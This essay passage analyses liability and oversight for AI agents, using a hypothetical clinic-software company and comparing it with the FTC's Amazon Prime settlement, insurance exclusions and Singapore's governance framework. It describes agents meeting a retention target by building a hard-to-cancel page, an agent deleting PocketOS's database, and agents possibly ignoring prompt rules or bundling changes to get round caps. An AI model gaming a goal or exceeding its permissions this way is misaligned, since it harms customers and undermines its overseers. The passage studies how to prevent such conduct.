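Chun saw a real dispute about whether Prime was too hard to cancel, because customers could also cancel by phone, chat or e-mail, though few did. The parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, before a jury decided the question. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) notes that Lindsay and Ghani owed none of it. The court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction*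 (2025) requires them to follow rules on how Amazon sells and cancels Prime. The rules bind them for three years and Amazon for ten. Neither they nor Amazon admitted the FTC's allegations. Claims Journal's *Amazon, FTC Reach $2.5 Billion Deal in Prime Subscription Case* (2025) reports that Grandinetti was out of the case.

| | Amazon Prime | The clinic software |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | To "retain members who attempt to cancel" | "Raise retention by 5%" |
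| Screens | Three on which the customer had to confirm, by the court's count; the FTC counted four | Four, then an e-mail |
| Offer on the way out | Other payment plans | A discount |
| Other ways to cancel | At least four | None that the agents provided |
| Who could change it | Lindsay and Ghani, among others | Both founders |
| What those people knew | Repeated reports of customers' problems | Nothing until the manager complained |

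The founders meet the first part of the test more clearly than anyone at Amazon, since nobody else could overrule them. Their best defence under the second part is that they didn't know about the page, but that only works until they read the manager's complaint. They might know sooner if the agents send a weekly summary that mentions the page. Amazon expected people at a meeting to read the document under discussion, and Chun counted that as evidence against Grandinetti. A founder who leaves the summaries unopened could argue ignorance, but telling the agents to stop sending them might look like avoiding the truth.

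Orrick's *Amazon Ruling Marks New Era of Personal Liability for Execs* (2025) overstates the change in its title, because the ruling takes its test from older cases, many of them about small companies. In one, a court held the former president of Commerce Planet liable for about $18 million after the company signed people up for subscriptions they hadn't noticed. The Supreme Court has since barred the FTC from recovering money under the provision it used there, but the FTC can still seek money under the law on online subscriptions. Lindsay and Ghani could rely on Amazon to pay, but the FTC has more reason to pursue a founder personally when the company can't.

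### When the company is too poor to pay

Limited liability also weakens a company's reasons to be careful. Suppose the scheduling company has $200,000 in assets and its agents create a 1% chance of a $5 million harm. The expected harm is $50,000, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000. The other $48,000 of expected harm falls on the injured patients, and on health insurers and public services that pay for their care.

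If a $10,000 safeguard would remove the risk, it would be well worth buying for society, but the company would be spending $10,000 to save $2,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Stricter liability doesn't solve it, because even if any country's rules made the founders liable for every dollar of harm, their company would still have only $200,000.

Legislatures deal with the same problem on the roads by making drivers buy insurance. If an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, adding nothing for its costs or profit, compulsory cover would change the company's position as follows.

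| Cover | Premium | Company's own expected loss | Left for victims and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 | $48,000 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $2,000 | $38,000 |
| $5 million | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

Even with only $1 million of cover, the $10,000 safeguard would be worth buying, because it would save the company $12,000 in premium and expected losses. A $30,000 safeguard would be worth buying only with the larger policy.

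This depends on the insurer being able to tell which companies have the safeguard. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless companies the same premium. A company with $1 million of cover would then save only its own $2,000 by being careful, as before, and one with $5 million would save nothing. The insurance would compensate victims without making the agents safer.

Compulsory insurance also gives insurers the power to decide who may operate. If no insurer will cover a two-founder company that lets agents release changes, it has to stop operating. Some people would welcome that, since a business that can't pay for the harm it risks leaves its victims to bear the loss. But insurers might refuse because they lack data, rather than because the company is dangerous, and in 2026 many of them are trying to cover less AI risk.

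### What insurers cover in 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered a loss from AI whenever they would have covered the same loss from another cause. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lyons compares it to hacking, which insurers unintentionally covered twenty years ago, before they excluded it and sold separate cyber policies.

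The main change came in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office published three optional exclusions. The office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

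The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link, though they also tend to read exclusions narrowly, against the insurer. If agents wrote the update that stopped the medication reminders, the exclusion would probably apply to the patient's injury. If an employee wrote the update and an agent only tested it, the insurer would have a weaker case for denying cover. For a company whose agents write 90% of its code, the exclusion could remove most of its product cover.

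Nobody knows how widely insurers will use these forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would instead charge a higher premium to cover the risk. No leading court case had yet interpreted the exclusions. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies.

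The founders would need to check several policies, because each covers a different kind of loss.

| Policy | What it usually covers | How it might apply to the founders |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, libel and similar wrongs | Not the clinic's two months of charges; perhaps the patient's injury, unless an AI exclusion applies |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses from faulty software or services | Doubtful for the charges, because the page worked as designed and many policies exclude refunds |
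| Cyber | Hacking, data breaches and some outages | Neither the charges nor the injury; perhaps lost data |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers personally | Perhaps the cost of defending an FTC case, but often not the penalty |

Directors' and officers' insurance matters most to the founders personally, and it may have the broadest exclusion. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies, among others. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims about the use of AI, the company's AI policies and procedures, and any breach of a legal duty about AI. An investor who sued the founders for failing to supervise their agents would be making that kind of claim, so a founder whose policy has this exclusion might have to pay for a lawyer even if the claim was hopeless.

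AI agents make it harder for cyber insurers to define an attack. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) explains that cyber policies are mostly written for break-ins. Insurers including Beazley and QBE are reviewing their wording. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working for PocketOS and used a valid token, so an insurer could plausibly call the deletion a customer's mistake rather than an attack.

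Insurers have reason to be cautious. A faulty AI system can repeat the same error thousands of times before anyone notices, while a careless employee usually harms one customer at a time. Lyons points out that insurers also have little history of losses on which to base their prices. Many companies use the same few models, so a single update could produce claims from all of them at once. Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse to cover these companies at all.

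Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Armilla AI, Munich Re (through aiSure) and AXA XL sell cover for risks such as a model that performs worse than expected, gives false information or infringes someone's intellectual property. These policies would help a company whose agents misread its data. They are a poor fit for the cancellation page case, because the agents performed well on the measure the founders had given them.

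There is no standard yet for how a company proves that it controls its agents. One approach is to score a company's controls, as *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* did for the PocketOS deletion. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to collect the evidence itself. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

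Harbor's plan is untested, but the monitor would pay for what it missed, which would give it a reason to be careful that most tool providers lack. The monitor would have the most reason to look for the losses it insures. If its policy didn't cover overcharged customers, it would have little reason to block a $40 change to a cancellation page.

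## Setting limits, approvals and records so that someone can answer

An insurer probably won't check the cancellation page, so someone at the company has to. That person needs to see the page before the clinics do, have time to understand it and be able to reject it. The founders can arrange this with a written goal, limits on what the agents can do, decisions they keep for themselves, rules for when agents must ask, a way to stop everything, and a record of who authorised what. Each of these ordinary management tools can fail without anyone noticing.

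### What each tool prevents and how it fails

If founders name forbidden means along with the goal, agents are less likely to meet a target in a way the founders would have refused. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, an explicit ban stopped cheating that a general appeal to fairness mostly failed to stop. One focus group participant in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) works under a rules document that only people may edit, because it has to be short and precise and applies to both staff and agents. A ban fails when nobody thought of the harm, and agents may also break it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products around agents. Eight worried that agents would violate the policies in their prompts, and one said that such constraints "are not really constraints."

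Limits in software are stronger, because an agent can't reason its way to a permission it doesn't have. Limits on money, access and irreversible acts keep a mistake small. One IBM developer's agent can never use a confidential sales database together with Google Search. Another developer wanted people to be able to undo anything the agent did. But a limit can measure the wrong thing, as the founders' $500 limit did, or someone can leave a powerful credential within the agent's reach, as happened at PocketOS. Some acts also can't be fully undone. A refund doesn't give the clinic manager back the time she spent pursuing it.

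Keeping some decisions for the founders prevents agents from settling what the product is for. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, explains why letting agents decide and having a person check often saves little effort. Checking is worthwhile when it takes much less effort than doing the work, as when a person compares an extracted number with the original document. When the work is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. A founder who properly checks whether clinics should face four screens has done most of the work of deciding it, so she may as well decide before the agents build anything. Reserving decisions for founders fails when a reserved decision doesn't look like one, as with the default that kept charging the clinic manager.

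Escalation rules stop agents from guessing when their instructions don't cover a situation. These rules usually depend on the agent noticing a problem, and the clinic agents had no reason to suspect one. Triggers that a program can measure are safer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a trigger for when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The founders could require approval for any change that adds a step to something clinics already do. But if agents ask too often, people stop reading the requests. Van Heesch and colleagues call this "fly-by approval" and compare it to dismissing cookie banners.

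The power to stop agents and releases can limit how long a harm lasts. It was no use at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, but it could have helped the clinics, because the page stayed up for weeks. The employee should be able to stop releases without first proving the founders wrong. Stopping the agents leaves the page live, so the company also needs a quick way to restore the old version. Over time a company may become reluctant to stop its agents. Singapore's updated guidance, which Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises, warns that staff can lose the basic knowledge needed to do critical work by hand.

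A record of who authorised what, and why, prevents people from changing their account of a decision once it goes wrong. Most approval logs fail at this because they show only that somebody approved the change. A useful entry would include the person's name, what they looked at, which alternatives they rejected and their reason. "Approved after trying to cancel a test account, which took two clicks" is short, and someone can check it. The founder has to write the reason herself, since an agent could produce a convincing one for any decision. Keeping no such record wouldn't protect the founders from the FTC, which could still ask for the agents' logs.

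### When a review is worth its cost

The founders can't read everything, so they need a way to choose. A review is worth its cost if

c × p × L > r

where c is the chance that the review catches a fault, p is the chance that there is one, L is the loss it would cause and r is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches half of all faults, and 1% of changes have one. Then 0.5 × 0.01 × L has to exceed $50, so the review pays only if a fault would cost more than $10,000.

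The rule extends what *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls the standard cost-loss model, citing work that goes back to 1977. In that model a review always succeeds, so it pays whenever p is greater than r/L. For a $50 review and a $10,000 loss, the threshold is 0.5%. If the reviewer misses half the faults, the threshold doubles to 1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a more general version, in which a review pays if it lowers the chance of a fault by more than r/L. So a review that removes no faults, or introduces as many as it removes, isn't worth paying for, however large the loss.

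The loss L has to include harm to people outside the company. Suppose a founder thinks a change to the cancellation process has a 10% chance of stopping clinics from cancelling, and that if it does, ten clinics will each pay $100 a month for two extra months. The loss is $2,000, so a review that catches half of such faults is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $2,000, or $100, and she should pay for it if it costs $50. But if she counts only the refunds to clinics that complain, and expects two of the ten to do so, L falls to $400 and the review seems to be worth $20. The company would then skip the review because most of the affected clinics wouldn't complain.

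The value of c falls as volume rises, because the reviewer has less time for each change. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose members both review AI drafts and repair the errors they miss. Time spent on one draft delays everything else in the queue, so each review causes more total delay when the team is busier. The team's rational response is to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. The errors that get through then create extra work for the same people.

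At the clinic company, 200 changes a day with a 1% fault rate contain two faults. If the employee skims all 200 and catches 5% of the faults, they would find one every ten working days. If they instead properly review 25 randomly chosen changes and catch half the faults in those, they would find one every eight working days. If they can pick out 25 riskier changes, of which 4% are faulty, the same proper review would find one every two working days.

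The 5% may be too pessimistic, because a quick look can catch a surprising share of faults. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked drafts with planted faults. They caught 32% of the faults with one lookup and all of them with nine. This isn't direct evidence about people. But even if the employee's skim were three times as good as assumed, it would find a fault only every three or four days, so choosing the right changes would still be better.

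How the work is described can also lower c. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) cites research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, who found that people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. An 18% drop would lower c from 0.5 to 0.41 and raise the $10,000 threshold to about $12,200. If the founders call the agents "the growth team", more errors might therefore get through.

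The founders will have to estimate all these numbers, and p and L are the hardest. They shouldn't leave the estimates to the agents that proposed the change. A rough estimate is often enough. If a fault could lead to an $80,000 injury, a $50 review that catches half of such faults pays for itself when the chance of such a fault is above 0.125%, so a change to the medication reminders almost certainly deserves a review.

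### Answering for a change, a batch or a whole system

The company also has to choose what the named person answers for. The table compares four arrangements, assuming the agents would produce 200 changes a day without a cap.

| Arrangement | What the person answers for | Would they look at the cancellation page? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each change | Every change they sign | Yes, for under two minutes | Approval becomes a formality |
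| A random sample of ten a day | The general quality of the changes | Probably not; the chance is 5% | A single bad change is easy to miss |
| Ownership of a week's batch | What the batch does to customers | Only if a summary or a complaint points to it | Nobody can know a thousand changes well |
| A cap of 25 changes a day | Every change they sign | Yes, for 15 minutes | Agents may pack more into each change |

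Sampling is a good way to estimate p, but a poor way to catch the cancellation page. Over 20 working days, the employee would review 200 changes. If 1% are faulty and the employee catches half the faults, there is a 63% chance of finding at least one. The sample should be larger when the stakes are higher. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model in which unreviewed actions do more harm as their share grows, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, it is best to review about a fifth of actions. If the harm is 80% of the cost, the best share is 92%, and if it exceeds the cost, every action should be reviewed. These results come from illustrative numbers, and the model overstates the value of reviewing because it assumes that reviewed actions do no harm.

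Romanchuk and Bondar suggested, as one option, making someone responsible for whole batches. The owner of a week's batch at the clinic company could truthfully tell the manager, "I released a thousand changes and read the fifty that affected customers most, and here is how I chose them." The manager could then question that choice. This is better than a thousand approvals that imply every change was reviewed. The owner needs figures on what happened to clinics as well as on retention, and the power to reverse the batch. Without these, the owner is a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they could not see or undo.

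The 22 people in the focus group had discussed the same problem in July 2026. They agreed that a person must always be accountable. One said that nobody should ever say "the AI did it", and another, speaking from a legal point of view, wanted one human "who I can punish". But some doubted this would work for a very large system. One participant expected that people wouldn't accept a single person answering for it, so either the AI's supplier would have to pay for the damage or the company would need enough staff to oversee the system properly. Another was comfortable not knowing how a component worked inside, provided it was contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside.

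It is much more realistic for one person to answer for a contained system, but the company still has to measure the right behaviour. The cancellation page was a small, contained part of the product, and it was doing well by the measure the founders had chosen.

The group also agreed to match oversight to "criticality", which they defined as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. This makes sense for software architecture, where an early mistake can be expensive to correct for years. But it would give the wrong result for the cancellation page, which the agents built for $40 and could have replaced for about the same amount. Harm to customers needs to count separately from the cost of changing the code.

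A cap on pace is the simplest of the four arrangements, and the only one that gives the reviewer time for every change. But if the founders cap the number of changes and not their size, the agents may bundle eight changes into one. Companies can combine the arrangements, for example by having a founder approve every change to billing, capping those proposals at two a day, and reviewing a sample of all other changes.

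### A mandate for the clinic agents

The founders could have expanded their six-word instruction into a single page like this one. In this example, the company again has 200 clinics and loses eight a month.

| Heading | Instruction to the agents |
|---|---|
| Goal | Between January and June, reduce the clinics we lose from eight a month to seven or fewer on average. Count a clinic as lost on the day it first tries to cancel. |
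| Reason | We want clinics to stay because the software saves them work. |
| Forbidden means | Do not make it slower or harder to cancel, get a refund or reach a person. Do not charge a clinic for time after it asks to leave. |
| You may decide | Onboarding guides, help pages and repairs to existing features. Try each change on 20 clinics for a week first. |
| The first founder decides | Anything that affects prices, discounts, billing, cancellation, patient data or messages to patients. Send at most two proposals a day, before you build them. |
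| Limits | Spend up to $500 in total. Release up to 25 changes a day, each with one purpose. You have no access to billing code and cannot delete live data. |
| Ask first | If a plan would improve the figure but leave some clinics worse off, if it adds a step to anything clinics already do, or if you are unsure what this page allows. |
| Stopping | Either founder or the employee can halt all releases at any time and restore the previous version, without giving a reason. |
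| Record | For each decision under "The first founder decides", the founder writes down what she looked at, what she rejected and why. |
| Who answers | The first founder answers to clinics, and the second founder when she is away. |
| Expiry | This page expires on 30 June. Only a founder may edit it. |

The new definition of a lost clinic probably helps most. Under it, a clinic stuck on the third screen is already lost, so the agents gain nothing by making the process longer. The ban, the first founder's decision and the lack of access to billing code would also have been obstacles to the page. Having several obstacles is useful because the agents might interpret one in a way the founders didn't intend.

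Two proposals a day would take the founder about half an hour. A trial on 20 clinics is too small to show whether retention improved, but a harmful change would affect only a tenth as many clinics.

The mandate protects patients' messages because the medication reminders went wrong in an earlier version of the example. A real first draft would lack that hindsight and miss something equally important. The founders would then have to rely on the agents asking, someone stopping the release, and a record that helps them write a better second draft. The founder who signs the mandate also can't later claim that nobody had decided how the agents were to raise retention.

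### What developers do in practice

The IBM developers mostly reduced risk by making their products less agentic. Fifteen of the 35 restricted how far an agent could adapt, for example by giving it fixed steps or a fixed format for its answers. Eight limited the agent's tools, seven had people approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier problems. One replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow. These counts cover only the developers who mentioned each approach in an hour-long interview, so more may have used it.

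These restrictions make the product less useful, so developers hesitate. Twelve described a trade-off between safety and performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work that controls require. The founders would face the same trade-off, because the mandate removes most of the speed that made the agents attractive.

Fourteen developers used a checker, often another model, to review the agent's actions or results. Seventeen worried that controls could behave inconsistently, often because many controls also run on language models. One said that such a control introduces "another point of failure". A second agent could screen the clinic company's changes for a founder, but she would be unwise to rely on that screening instead of withholding a permission from the first agent.

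Responsibility was often unclear at IBM too, even though the company has an AI ethics board. Fifteen developers described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. One would try to make the agent's results reproducible, but considered anything beyond that the organisation's responsibility. Another thought an office worker should take the blame when the agent performed badly, because it was the worker's tool. A third didn't want anyone to lose their job over an agent's mistake.

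There is little evidence on whether these controls reduce harm. Lee and colleagues recorded what developers at one company said they did, and chose developers who had already worked on these risks. The focus group was a single 90-minute discussion, and 12 of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire worked in universities. Neither study measured harm. The best evidence comes from tests of single controls. For example, Wang and colleagues found that agents caused no harm when a user had to confirm the action. It remains unknown whether a mandate with a named owner leads to fewer trapped customers or only makes it easier to assign blame.

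### What Singapore asks of named people

Singapore's IMDA published some of the most detailed official guidance on these questions in January 2026 and updated it in May. Its framework holds organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and prepare users for their own responsibilities.

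IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the goals, permitted uses and escalation route. Product teams would design, test and monitor the agents, security teams would set basic protections and attack the system to find weaknesses, and users would take training and report problems. People should approve high-stakes and irreversible actions, and the organisation should regularly audit whether their oversight still works. According to Baker McKenzie, the May update suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. An override rate can't distinguish informed agreement from automatic approval, as Douer and Meyer's measure showed. Response times help, because a reviewer who approves a four-screen page in three seconds hasn't read it.

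The framework emphasises accountability but does not always require an agent to be linked to a named person. Each agent should have its own identity, which the organisation may need to link to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If the link is only to a supervising agent, a clinic manager who wants an explanation won't get much of one. The organisation should also record who delegated what, and as a rule of thumb nobody should give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. That rule is useful in a large organisation, but it would not have restrained the founders, who have every permission at their own company.

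The update added case studies, some of which appear in Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorts its IT agent's actions by severity, reversibility and how feasible it is for people to oversee them. The agent resets passwords by itself, and the company audits the resets biweekly. For riskier repairs, the agent proposes a solution and waits for approval. It can't change permissions at all. The cancellation page might have counted as low-risk by these criteria because it was easy to reverse, but a biweekly audit could still have found it before the manager's second monthly charge.

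GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in phases. It started with its own staff and low-risk systems, without external tools, and used what it learned to reduce the mental load on the people approving actions. In the case studies, organisations describe their own work, and Rajah & Tann's head of technology contributed to the update, so the studies are more useful as examples than as evidence of success.

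The government is also building a system to track which AI agents public officers use and who owns them, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). In November, the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry that would let different parties verify an agent's identity and what it may do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that she supported the proposal's aim but said the government would first assess whether a national registry was necessary.

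The framework is guidance, but existing law still applies to agents. Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that the government is considering how to strengthen its rules. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* reports that on 6 November the government's cyber and digital agencies warned users that they might be liable for what their personal agents do, depending on the circumstances.

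A three-person company would struggle to follow the framework's division of roles. The founder who writes the mandate would also approve the agents' proposals and audit her own approvals. She could ask someone outside the company, such as an investor or a friendly clinic manager, to read ten of her recorded reasons every few months. That would take a couple of hours. A clinic manager would be more likely than either founder to ask why leaving takes four screens.
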